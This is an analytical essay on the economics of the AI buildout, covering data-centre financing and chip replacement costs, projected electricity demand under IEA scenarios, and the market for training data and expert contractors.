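The hyperscalers at first paid for most of their data centres from the profits of their existing businesses. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies would then need outside money to keep spending at that rate, even if they paid their shareholders nothing.

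Much of that money reaches the data centres through separate companies. An investment fund and a hyperscaler can set up a company that owns one campus, borrows to build it, and repays the debt from the hyperscaler's rent. The debt may then stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Meta did something like this when it sold 80% of its stake in Hyperion, a two-gigawatt project costing about $30 billion. That cost is close to what Van Nieuwerburgh's prices imply for two gigawatts of buildings and power infrastructure alone, so it probably excludes the chips.

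OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and couldn't easily borrow enough to build data centres themselves. They rent computing from hyperscalers, and lenders finance the buildings because the hyperscalers have good credit. The lenders therefore depend on the AI companies' customers, even though their contract is with a hyperscaler, which is a much safer tenant.

The bank Morgan Stanley expects outside capital to fund more than half of the roughly $2.9 trillion that the hyperscalers' extra computing will require in 2025–2028. It expects about 60% of the total to be equity, meaning owners' money, and 40% to be debt. About 70% of the debt would come from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies.

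Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the 60–40 split hides how much debt some of the assets carry. The hyperscalers mostly buy the computers with their own money, while outside lenders finance the buildings, where debt is often 70–80% of the value. If a $100 million building with $75 million of debt loses $30 million in value, the owner loses its entire $25 million stake and the lenders lose $5 million. With debt of 40%, the lenders would lose nothing. According to Mint, he is also concerned that little is publicly reported about these deals, so outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the losses.

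### The cost of replacing the chips

AI chips wear out or fall behind newer ones much sooner than railway tracks and motorways, which can last for decades with repairs. About two-thirds of the cost of a data-centre campus goes on computers and networking. Lenders have begun to accept this equipment as collateral, as they do aircraft, but its resale value is harder to predict.

The yearly cost of replacing a stock of computers is roughly its purchase price divided by its lifetime in years. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, computers and networking cost about $28 billion per gigawatt, so 183 gigawatts' worth would cost $5.1 trillion. The table is based on the assumptions that nominal GDP grows by 5% a year, to about $41.5 trillion in 2032, and that new equipment costs as much per gigawatt as the old.

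| Lifetime of the equipment | Replacement cost per year | Share of GDP in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.7 trillion | 4.1% |
| 5 years | $1.0 trillion | 2.5% |
| 8 years | $0.6 trillion | 1.5% |

If chips last five years, replacing them would alone take about as large a share of GDP as the whole buildout did in late 2026. Investment in computing could therefore stay high as a share of GDP after the number of data centres stopped growing, as long as computing earned enough to pay for the new chips. The new chips would do more calculations with the same power, so total compute would keep rising. If the owners couldn't afford replacements, the stock would lose most of its value within a few years.

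### Whether the spending will fall

Stephen Brown, chief North America economist at the research firm Capital Economics, told CBS News that if investment continued at this level, the major AI companies would need $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely. OpenAI's annualised revenue in August 2026 was about a fiftieth of that, but it had tripled in a year. Even if growth slowed to a doubling each year, OpenAI alone would reach $2 trillion in 2032. But $2 trillion is about 5% of what US GDP might be by then, and customers would have to find that money, perhaps by spending less on wages.

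Slok warns that hyperscaler spending could fall as quickly as it is rising. By his figures, it is growing by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year, compared with 0.5 points in the fastest phase of the housing boom and 0.15 in the telecoms boom. Housing investment dropped from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008, which made a severe recession worse, while the telecoms bust contributed to a mild recession.

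If AI spending fell, imports would limit the damage to the US economy. When a company cancels an order for foreign servers, much of the lost production is in Taiwan or Mexico, whereas cancelling a house puts local builders out of work. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1% off US growth. Share prices matter more, because people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. Brown thinks a 20% fall in the stock market would turn a 0.5% boost to growth into a 0.5% drag. In Furman's model, an end to both the data-centre boom and the gains in AI shares lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession.

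These estimates cover spending and share prices. If data centre owners also defaulted, lenders might cut credit to other businesses. That risk is hard to judge because much of the debt is private. I expect the housing comparison to overstate the direct loss of production, but it may be a better guide to the financial risk.

The strongest evidence for continued growth is that suppliers still can't keep up with demand. Memory prices are rising, as we would expect in a shortage, and the forecasts in Slok's note have the hyperscalers' spending levelling off in 2027–2029 rather than falling. According to Mint, analysts expect five hyperscalers' capital spending to total $4.2 trillion in the four years to 2029. But the companies building data centres are the ones ordering the chips, so a chip shortage shows that these companies are confident but doesn't show that their customers will pay.

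Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask what growth would be consistent with so much investment. In their scenarios, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030, a range that includes both a large industry and a transformed economy. Their method treats investors' judgement as evidence, so it can't show whether the investors are right.

### From 3% to half

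Slok's figure for the investment share of GDP in 2027 is 3.1%, which is far from an economy primarily organised around computing. If the share then rose by 0.85 percentage points a year, it would take 55 years to reach half of GDP, in 2082. However, Slok's figures rise from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027, doubling about every 20 months. At that pace, the share would reach half after four more doublings, in about 2034.

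Both dates are extrapolations, not forecasts. The annual rise of 0.85 points is the pace between 2025 and 2027, and the same forecasts show almost no rise in the two years after that. Nothing in the economics of data centres makes the share grow by a fixed number of points or a fixed percentage for decades.

On the doubling path, money soon becomes a limit. The third doubling would take computing to 24.8% of GDP, more than all US private investment today, including every house and factory. Even if Americans stopped building everything else, they would have to consume less, cut public spending or borrow from abroad to pay for the rest. The US government taxed and borrowed on a similar scale to pay for the Second World War, but only briefly.

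If the owners of computing reinvested 80% of their income and nobody else contributed, they would have to receive 62.5% of everything the economy produced to hold the share at half.

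## The electricity that training and running AI require

The amount of electricity a company needs to run its chips depends on the number of calculations, the speed of the chips and the power they draw.

### From calculations to terawatt-hours

Chips rarely work at their peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The fraction of the peak that they reach on average is their utilisation. Two formulas turn an amount of calculation into an amount of energy:

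chip-seconds = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

energy = chip-seconds × power per chip

A chip-second is one chip working for one second. The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by the server, the network and the cooling, or the estimate of electricity use will be too low.

Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the one that produced Grok 4. Suppose that each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, that utilisation is 40%, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with everything included. Then

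5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds

1.25 × 10¹² × 1,400 watts = 1.75 × 10¹⁵ joules ≈ 0.49 terawatt-hours

A joule is the energy of one watt sustained for one second, and a terawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), so a run like this would account for about 0.1% of that total.

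With 100,000 chips, the run takes 145 days and draws 140 megawatts. With 200,000 chips, it takes half as long and draws twice the power, so it uses the same energy. A developer that wants to finish sooner therefore needs a larger grid connection, though its electricity bill stays about the same.

The result depends heavily on utilisation, which developers seldom publish. At 30% instead of 40%, the run would use 0.65 terawatt-hours. The final run also uses only part of the electricity a model requires. If most research compute goes to smaller test runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the research behind a model uses more than twice as much energy as its final training.

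### Questions, long answers and agents

The same formulas work for inference. A language model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each number it uses to produce a token. A model that uses 100 billion of its numbers for each token therefore needs 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 300-token answer. Utilisation is usually lower than in training, because a model writes its tokens one after another and the chips spend much of the time fetching numbers from memory. At 10% utilisation, the answer takes 0.6 chip-seconds and 840 joules, or 0.23 watt-hours, which is what a 40-watt bulb uses in 21 seconds.

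This figure is calculated, and a real service could use several times more or less. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. Its comparisons suggest that a short answer uses little electricity. A simple text query typically takes less than a television does over the same time, and if AI answered every conventional internet search with a simple text reply, the total would be under 4 terawatt-hours a year. Four terawatt-hours would power about 17 trillion answers at 0.23 watt-hours each, or nearly six a day for everyone on Earth for a year.

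Longer tasks use much more electricity. A reasoning model's answer of 6,000 tokens, including its working, would take about 4.7 watt-hours. The IEA reports that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. A task that took 1,000 times as much would use 233 watt-hours. If everyone on Earth gave an agent one such task a day, the agents would use about 700 terawatt-hours a year, more than all data centres used in 2025.

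But the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that continued for one more year, the same tasks would need 70 terawatt-hours. Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Kim and colleagues, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), cite a historical improvement of about 1.3-fold a year in the number of calculations that leading AI chips perform per unit of energy. The remaining factor of nearly eight has to come from smaller models, better software and fuller use of the chips.

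Electricity consumption in AI-focused data centres still grew by 50% in 2025. Because energy per task fell tenfold, the number of tasks of a fixed kind would have had to grow about 15-fold to use that much electricity, assuming that training's share of the energy stayed the same. The major model providers reported three times as many active users, so each user would have been doing the equivalent of five times as much. If efficiency gains caused this growth, it is an extreme rebound effect, but better models may have caused much of it.

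### What the IEA expects by 2030

The IEA published its annual *World Energy Outlook* on 19 November 2026. In its Stated Policies Scenario, data centres use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI-optimised centres account for about 75% of the increase (Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* gives the main figures). Earlier in the year, the agency had projected 950 terawatt-hours.

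Even 1,000 terawatt-hours would be a small part of the world's electricity. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, which makes data centres' share 1.7%. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast of 33,600 terawatt-hours for 2030, so 1,000 would raise the share to about 3%. Data centres would account for roughly a tenth of the growth in demand over those five years, and factories, electric vehicles and air conditioners for much of the rest.

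Data centres' share of all energy is smaller still. The Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports from the same *Outlook* that electricity provided 23% of the energy people and businesses used in 2025, so data centres used about 0.4% of the total.

The IEA also uses satellite images to track 93 large sites built for AI. Their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, reaching 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. Sites drawing 50 gigawatts continuously would use 438 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

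Data centres don't run at full capacity, however. The world has about 120 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, and the IEA expects another 120 by 2030. Consumption of 485 terawatt-hours is an average of 55 gigawatts, less than half of the present capacity. Some of the difference arises because the capacity figure is more recent. Owners also fill new buildings with servers gradually, and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Multiplying announced gigawatts by the hours in a year will therefore overestimate electricity use by a factor of about two, even if developers build everything they announce.

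If the compute for the largest training run rises fivefold a year, and chips do 1.3 times as many calculations per unit of energy each year, the energy for the largest run rises about 3.8-fold a year. In 2029, four years after Grok 4, the largest run would use about 106 terawatt-hours. If it also lasted 145 days, it would draw about 30 gigawatts, more than half of what all 93 sites will have when complete. Electricity, as well as the supply of chips, will therefore probably slow the growth in compute before 2029 unless chips become more efficient much faster.

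### Fuels, emissions and the years after 2030

The main source of electricity for data centres varies by region. The IEA expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for US data centres by 2030. It expects coal to supply about half for AI data centres in China, and renewables about 70% for data centres in the European Union. TRT Haber reports that by August 2026 the agency had counted plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas-fired power stations linked to US data centres, nearly as much as all the gas-fired capacity in the European Union. The plans for Canada came to 11 gigawatts and those for the rest of the world to four.

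Most of the US power stations must either be meant for after this decade or never be built. If 180 gigawatts of gas plants ran continuously, they would generate almost 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, far more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030.

The agency expects emissions from powering data centres to rise by 70% by 2030. In its earlier report, it projected that they would reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, double their present level but only about 2% of the world's electricity-sector emissions.

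AI may affect energy use more outside data centres than inside them. The IEA estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, and that established uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 terawatt-hours), more than three times what data centres would use in 2030. But firms would have to overcome barriers to adoption to achieve these savings, whereas developers are already building the data centres.

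The *Outlook*'s main scenarios differ in energy policy. Evans (2026) explains in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* that Current Policies includes only measures already in force, Stated Policies adds firmly developed plans, and the net-zero scenario works backwards from a limit on global warming. These assumptions don't determine how much AI people will use, for which the IEA's 2025 report had separate cases. The highest case is around 4.4% of world electricity in 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. In 2026 the agency said that electricity use after 2030 could be higher than it had expected, because companies are investing to relieve the shortages and adopting the most energy-intensive kinds of AI.

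### Where data centres already use a large share

Data centres account for over 20% of electricity consumption in Ireland and over 10% in at least five US states, according to the IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean*. A single large data centre can draw as much power as a steel mill with an electric arc furnace. Some authorities have temporarily stopped accepting new data-centre contracts.

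The data centres planned in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the grids there now supply at their busiest. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed schemes in the United Kingdom could need 50 gigawatts, five more than the country's present peak. An IEA commentary gives lower figures for the larger countries in the European Union. If developers completed every project, data-centre capacity would equal 5–10% of today's peak demand in Germany and France, and around 10% in Spain and the Netherlands.

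The IEA says that not all of this capacity will be built. Grid companies still have to decide which projects are serious before they spend years building lines for them.

Data centres are likely to drive about half of the growth in electricity demand in the United States this decade and about a tenth of the growth worldwide, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). Computing could therefore become the main reason to build power stations in the United States while still using a small share of the world's electricity.

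### When efficiency can offset demand

The IEA's detailed figures stop well before mid-century. For a longer view, Kim and colleagues added AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates energy, land use and emissions. GCAM looks for prices at which supply matches demand, taking the growth of the economy as given. In their version, AI computing is an industry like cement or aluminium, and it competes with other users for electricity. Its electricity use is

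E = S × γ

where S is the number of calculations and γ (gamma) is the energy that each one takes, including cooling and networking.

In the baseline scenario, γ stays constant, and AI data centres in the United States use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly 10% of the country's electricity. γ falls in two other scenarios. In the Rapid scenario, computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, a gain of about 34% a year. In the Slow scenario, it improves by "roughly 180% per decade", which is 11% a year if 180% is the increase, or 6% if performance reaches 180% of its starting level.

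Electricity use falls whenever efficiency improves faster than the number of calculations grows. The baseline holds efficiency constant, so the rise from 420 to 830 terawatt-hours comes entirely from additional calculations, whose number grows by only 3.5% a year. Either rate of efficiency improvement is enough to offset that growth. In the Rapid scenario, electricity use falls so far that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test.

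Demand for AI grows faster than efficiency when incomes have a stronger effect on AI use, or when efficiency stops improving. With Rapid improvement, electricity use grows only if income has a very strong effect, at least until the efficiency gains run out. With Slow improvement, a moderately strong effect is enough. The timing of the gains can shift by decades the point at which demand starts to outpace efficiency.

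The scenarios are useful for showing how the two rates interact, but the growth in S looks far too low for the near future. The model has S growing by a few per cent a year, while the computing power of new AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The Rapid scenario's efficiency gains are close to the historical trend for AI chips, so they don't explain the implausible result. If calculations grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, electricity use would rise by about 90% a year. That is faster than the 50% rise at AI-focused centres in 2025, perhaps because many of the chips arrived late in the year.

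The baseline value of γ, about 77 trillionths of a joule per FLOP, raises another doubt because the training example above gives only 3.5 trillionths (1,400 watts divided by 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s). Kim and colleagues had doubled the value they found in the literature so that the model would match observed electricity use. The model's electricity figures are therefore tied to real statistics, but its count of calculations isn't a good guide to how much AI that electricity would provide.

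### Connections, transformers, turbines and on-site power

The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about as much as it expects suppliers to be able to support. The agency says that shortages of chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment "moderate our outlook", and it expects these shortages to last several years. The projection therefore depends partly on how fast factories and grid companies can work.

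A new data centre usually has to wait for a grid connection. The grid company must check that its lines and substations can carry the extra load at the busiest hour of the year, and reinforce them if they can't. Developers can build a data centre much faster than that. The IEA estimated in 2025 that grid congestion puts about 20% of data-centre projects at risk (Latitude Media, *Global grid congestion puts 20% of data center projects at risk*). Half of the US data centres under development are in places that already have over a gigawatt of data centres, where the queues for grid connections are longest.

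Much of the grid's capacity is unused outside the busiest hours, so data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to use less power during those hours. The IEA found that if they did this for 0.1–1% of the time (nine to 88 hours a year), existing electricity systems could accommodate all the new data-centre capacity expected by 2035. A developer can pause a training run for an hour more easily than it can stop answering customers' questions, although pausing leaves expensive chips idle. The estimate is for whole electricity systems, and a single overloaded line can still delay a project.

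A data centre also needs transformers to lower the voltage of its electricity in stages, because long-distance lines use high voltages to reduce losses. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects a further fourfold rise by 2027, when a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The agency warns that this will test the supply of transformers and power electronics, some of which depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

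AI servers also draw power unevenly. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then all pause to exchange results, so the load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Operators use batteries to smooth the swings. Data centres could have 20–25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030, which might also help the grid if operators had a reason to share it.

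New power stations depend on gas turbines, at least in the United States. Orders for turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Manufacturers are reluctant to build more factories because the boom may end, although higher demand has made some of these companies more valuable. The IEA found that the share prices of turbine and electrical-equipment makers have become more closely linked to AI since the launch of ChatGPT. Those of energy companies in general have not, because AI's demand is too small a part of their business.

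Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate electricity on site, but this uses more of the scarce turbines than grid supply would. On a grid, other power stations can cover for one that fails, whereas a data centre that powers itself needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that such a data centre needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand.

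The IEA expects data centres to have 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. After allowing for spare capacity, this could meet about 9–21 gigawatts of demand, compared with the 120 gigawatts of new data centres expected by then. Satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects. Most developers would still rather connect to the grid.

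Data-centre companies are willing to pay for on-site power because electricity is cheap compared with chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the computers in a one-gigawatt campus cost about $5.6 billion for each year of a five-year life. A continuous gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour. Paying twice as much for power would therefore cost a company far less than leaving its chips unused for a year. High electricity prices alone are unlikely to stop data centres from growing, though they could push out factories that make less money from each unit of electricity.

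### How long it would take to reach half

Growth from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030 is 15.6% a year. Suppose that rate continued, while all other electricity use grew by 3% a year from its 2025 level of about 28,100 terawatt-hours. Other uses start out 58 times as large, so

years to reach half = ln(58) / [ln(1.156) − ln(1.03)] ≈ 35

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Data centres would use more electricity than everything else combined from about 2060. The 3% is close to the growth in the *Outlook*, where world generation rises by 3.1% a year between 2025 and 2035.

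Changing the growth rates gives these waiting times:

| Data-centre growth per year | Other uses grow 2% | Other uses grow 3% | Other uses grow 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 years | 62 years | 72 years |
| 15.6% | 32 years | 35 years | 38 years |
| 20% | 25 years | 27 years | 28 years |
| 30% | 17 years | 17 years | 18 years |

The starting figure matters much less than the growth rates. If data centres had used 20% more electricity in 2025 than estimated, they would reach half of all electricity use less than two years sooner. If their use grew by 3.5% a year, as in Kim and colleagues' baseline after 2030, they would take more than 700 years to reach it.

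Even steady growth of 15.6% a year would bring data centres to 5.2% of world electricity use in 2035, above the 4.4% in the highest case of the IEA's 2025 report. But AI-focused centres are growing faster than ordinary ones, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030. TRT Haber puts the increase at 350 terawatt-hours, which implies that they used about 175 in 2025. If their consumption kept tripling every five years, they alone would use half of the world's electricity in about 27 years.

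All of these dates are hard to believe without a very different economy, because so much electricity would be needed. By 2060, data centres would use almost 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, 164 times as much as in 2025. The world's electricity supply would have to be growing by 9.3% a year, compared with the 3.8% the IEA expects in 2027. Total electricity use would be about 159,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the energy of every kind that people and businesses use today. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, data centres that used 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, running continuously, would cost around $370 trillion, or 12 years of the United States' present output.

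If supply can't grow that fast, computing can reach half of the total only if other users consume less. Suppose total supply grows by 3.1% a year, as in the *Outlook*, and data centres' consumption still grows by 15.6%. At first, other users can also consume more each year. But once data centres use about a fifth of the total, in around 2047, their growth takes up the entire yearly increase in supply, and other users' consumption has to fall from then on. Data centres would reach half in about 2055, five years sooner than in the first projection, and other users together would have a fifth less electricity than in 2047.

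## Data and human work as inputs to AI

Developers need data as well as chips and electricity to make a useful model. Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which computers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Post-training then uses much smaller amounts of specialised material, such as experts' answers and scored tasks, to make the model better at particular kinds of work. Developers took most of the pre-training text from the web without paying for it, but they have to pay people for much of the post-training material, and an industry has grown up to supply it.

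### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, with figures updated later) estimates that the web pages listed by search engines held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Developers can use only 10–40% of this text without making their models worse, but they can train on that portion several times. These two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

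The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The full projection, which also accounts for limits on compute, is that developers will have used all the public text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Training on all of it would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4 used. An electricity shortage that slowed the growth of training runs would therefore also delay the date.

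Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all the private text on social networks and messaging apps would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and would seriously invade people's privacy. Paying people to write more wouldn't produce nearly enough text either. Ten million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, less than a quarter of the effective stock, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

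Some developers pay to license archives that they can't freely use. Reddit told investors in February 2024 that its data-licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That payment was compensation for past copying, but it is far larger than either licensing figure. Most prices are secret, so any total for the licensing market would be a guess.

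### Training on tasks instead of text

Since the projection, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and they attribute 18 months of improvement to post-training. Models could therefore keep improving for a time without more public text.

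The tasks take place in environments, which often imitate ordinary software. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copied holiday-rental website. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a program checks its answer. The model learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because no attempt then scores higher than the others. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks as their models improve.

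Programs can make some of these tasks from work that people have already done. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software and automatically selected 21,336 that could serve as tasks. Software tests grade the model's repairs. Other programs insert new bugs into working code, so one piece of human work can yield many tasks.

Text written by models, known as synthetic data, is also plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. But Villalobos and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that training repeatedly on such text can make a model's output more uniform and less realistic. Synthetic data works best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can reject wrong answers. The shortage has therefore moved from text to reliable ways of checking answers. In fields such as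 medicine and law, checking still usually means paying an expert.

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach at Stanford and now trains AI. She asks a model questions based on cases from her own practice and rewrites answers that are misleading or unsafe. Experts in the same field agree on a list of criteria, called a rubric, and use it to grade the model. In mathematics, a student may mark the first wrong line in a model's working, correct it and let the model continue. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a friend who usually had to do this up to three or four times before the model got everything right.

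### What developers spend

A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviews. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

Developers pay these prices because bad tasks waste expensive compute. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, suppose that a model makes 64 attempts at a task and writes 500,000 tokens in each. At $15 per million tokens,

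500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the compute costs $2,400. One argument is that spending on tasks should rise in proportion to spending on compute, because saving on one wastes the other. The people making this argument run a company that sells tasks. The $15 was also a retail price, which probably exceeded the developer's own cost. The argument still explains why data spending could grow along with data centres.

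OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, according to ForkLog, a technology news site. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* reports that the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, about nine times its data budget. Data spending may not rise relative to training, since a later projection, also in The Decoder, put training costs at nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade. If that is a five-year total, it averages about $88 billion a year, 11 times the data budget for 2030.

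Figures for Anthropic's annual spending on reinforcement learning (RL) environments differ by a factor of ten or more. Barber and Denain cite a report that the company discussed spending over $1 billion in a year, about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on research and training compute in 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, or around 1% of that compute spending. Companies don't always spend what they discuss, so I would put more weight on the lower figure for 2025, though the contracts were growing quickly.

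Mercor, which hires experts for AI developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. Model developers supplied 91% of it. These figures come from a Chinese article relaying The Information's report on a financial document (茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*). Mercor's annualised revenue had reached $2 billion in June, and it expected that rate to reach $2.8 billion by December, which would bring revenue for the whole year to about $1.8 billion. Its rival Surge took in over $1 billion in 2024, according to *Feeding the machine*. Some of the demand comes from China, where the six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms (EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*).

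The two companies' sales therefore come to about $3 billion a year, or more if Surge has grown. Gold cites an estimate from the research firm PitchBook that the whole business of helping developers with reinforcement learning is worth at least $17 billion, though it isn't clear whether this means yearly sales. Even if it does, $17 billion is less than 5% of the $384 billion a year that American businesses were spending on computers in early 2026, and $3 billion is less than 1%.

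### The people who do the work

Mercor's chief executive, Foody, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that more than five million experts in its network are being paid to train models. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, which was around $410 million in the first half of 2026. Divided among five million people, that is $82 each for six months, so most of the network must do little or no work. In February, Mercor was paying over $1.5 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026). That averages $50 a day per contractor, or an hour's work at a commonly advertised rate.

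A better measure is how much full-time work the money could buy. Someone who earned $50 an hour for 2,000 hours a year would make $100,000. Two-thirds of Mercor's annualised revenue in June would pay for about 13,000 such people. If the whole industry sold $17 billion a year and paid out the same share, that would pay for about 113,000.

Pay varies widely. About 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earn over $90 an hour, ForkLog reports, while Surge has paid around $30 for more general work. Advertised rates can also overstate what workers earn. The mathematics student in circe's essay was offered $50 an hour, but half his tasks were reviews at $25, and he earned nothing when the model solved his question too easily. A communications expert told bianet's *Humans in the machine* that a client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while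 tripling the number of workers on the project.

### Recording ordinary work

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in certain work applications. It wanted examples of how people use menus and shortcuts, which its models handled badly. It promised not to use the recordings to judge employees' performance (News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training*). The company was preparing to lay off around 10% of its workforce at the time (TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’*).

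More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the recording. Meta then let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June it decided to pause the whole programme because of security concerns (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*). Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) notes that accounts conflict on whether the recordings ever trained a model. The case shows how far a large employer was willing to go to collect data from its staff, but gives little evidence of what such recordings are worth.

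Other companies have collected the products of ordinary work. News Ghana relays a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from earlier jobs, after removing confidential material. The coding company Cursor can turn its customers' activity into training tasks, according to Barber and Denain. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on users' chats unless they opted out.

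All four companies build AI, so these cases don't show how common the practice is among other employers. None involves a school, hospital or other public service. The practice could spread more easily in the United States, where companies generally only have to tell employees about such surveillance, than in Europe, where the limits are much stricter, according to TechRadar.

### Whether people could be valued chiefly as data

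Meta still employed people to write software and sell advertising, and the recordings were a by-product. Human activity would be valued mainly as data only if buyers paid more for the record of the work than for its result. This is already true of Mercor's contractors, since the answers Chiao writes are for a model and no patient needs them. The claim is that this could become the norm.

Foody argues that demand for expertise grows as models improve. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and each includes work that nobody has yet tested a model on. Companies also have their own systems and standards, which a model can't learn in advance. His company profits if he is right, but its revenue growth is some evidence that better models haven't yet made experts unnecessary.

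However, Foody has also said that people will teach an agent a task once so that it can do the task a million times. If so, each piece of teaching replaces a great deal of work. If recordings of 1,000 accountants train a model as well as recordings of a million would, the developer has no reason to pay the other 999,000, even if their work is just as good. A change in tax law would require new recordings, but only from a few people. Data can therefore be very valuable in total even though most people's data sells for almost nothing.

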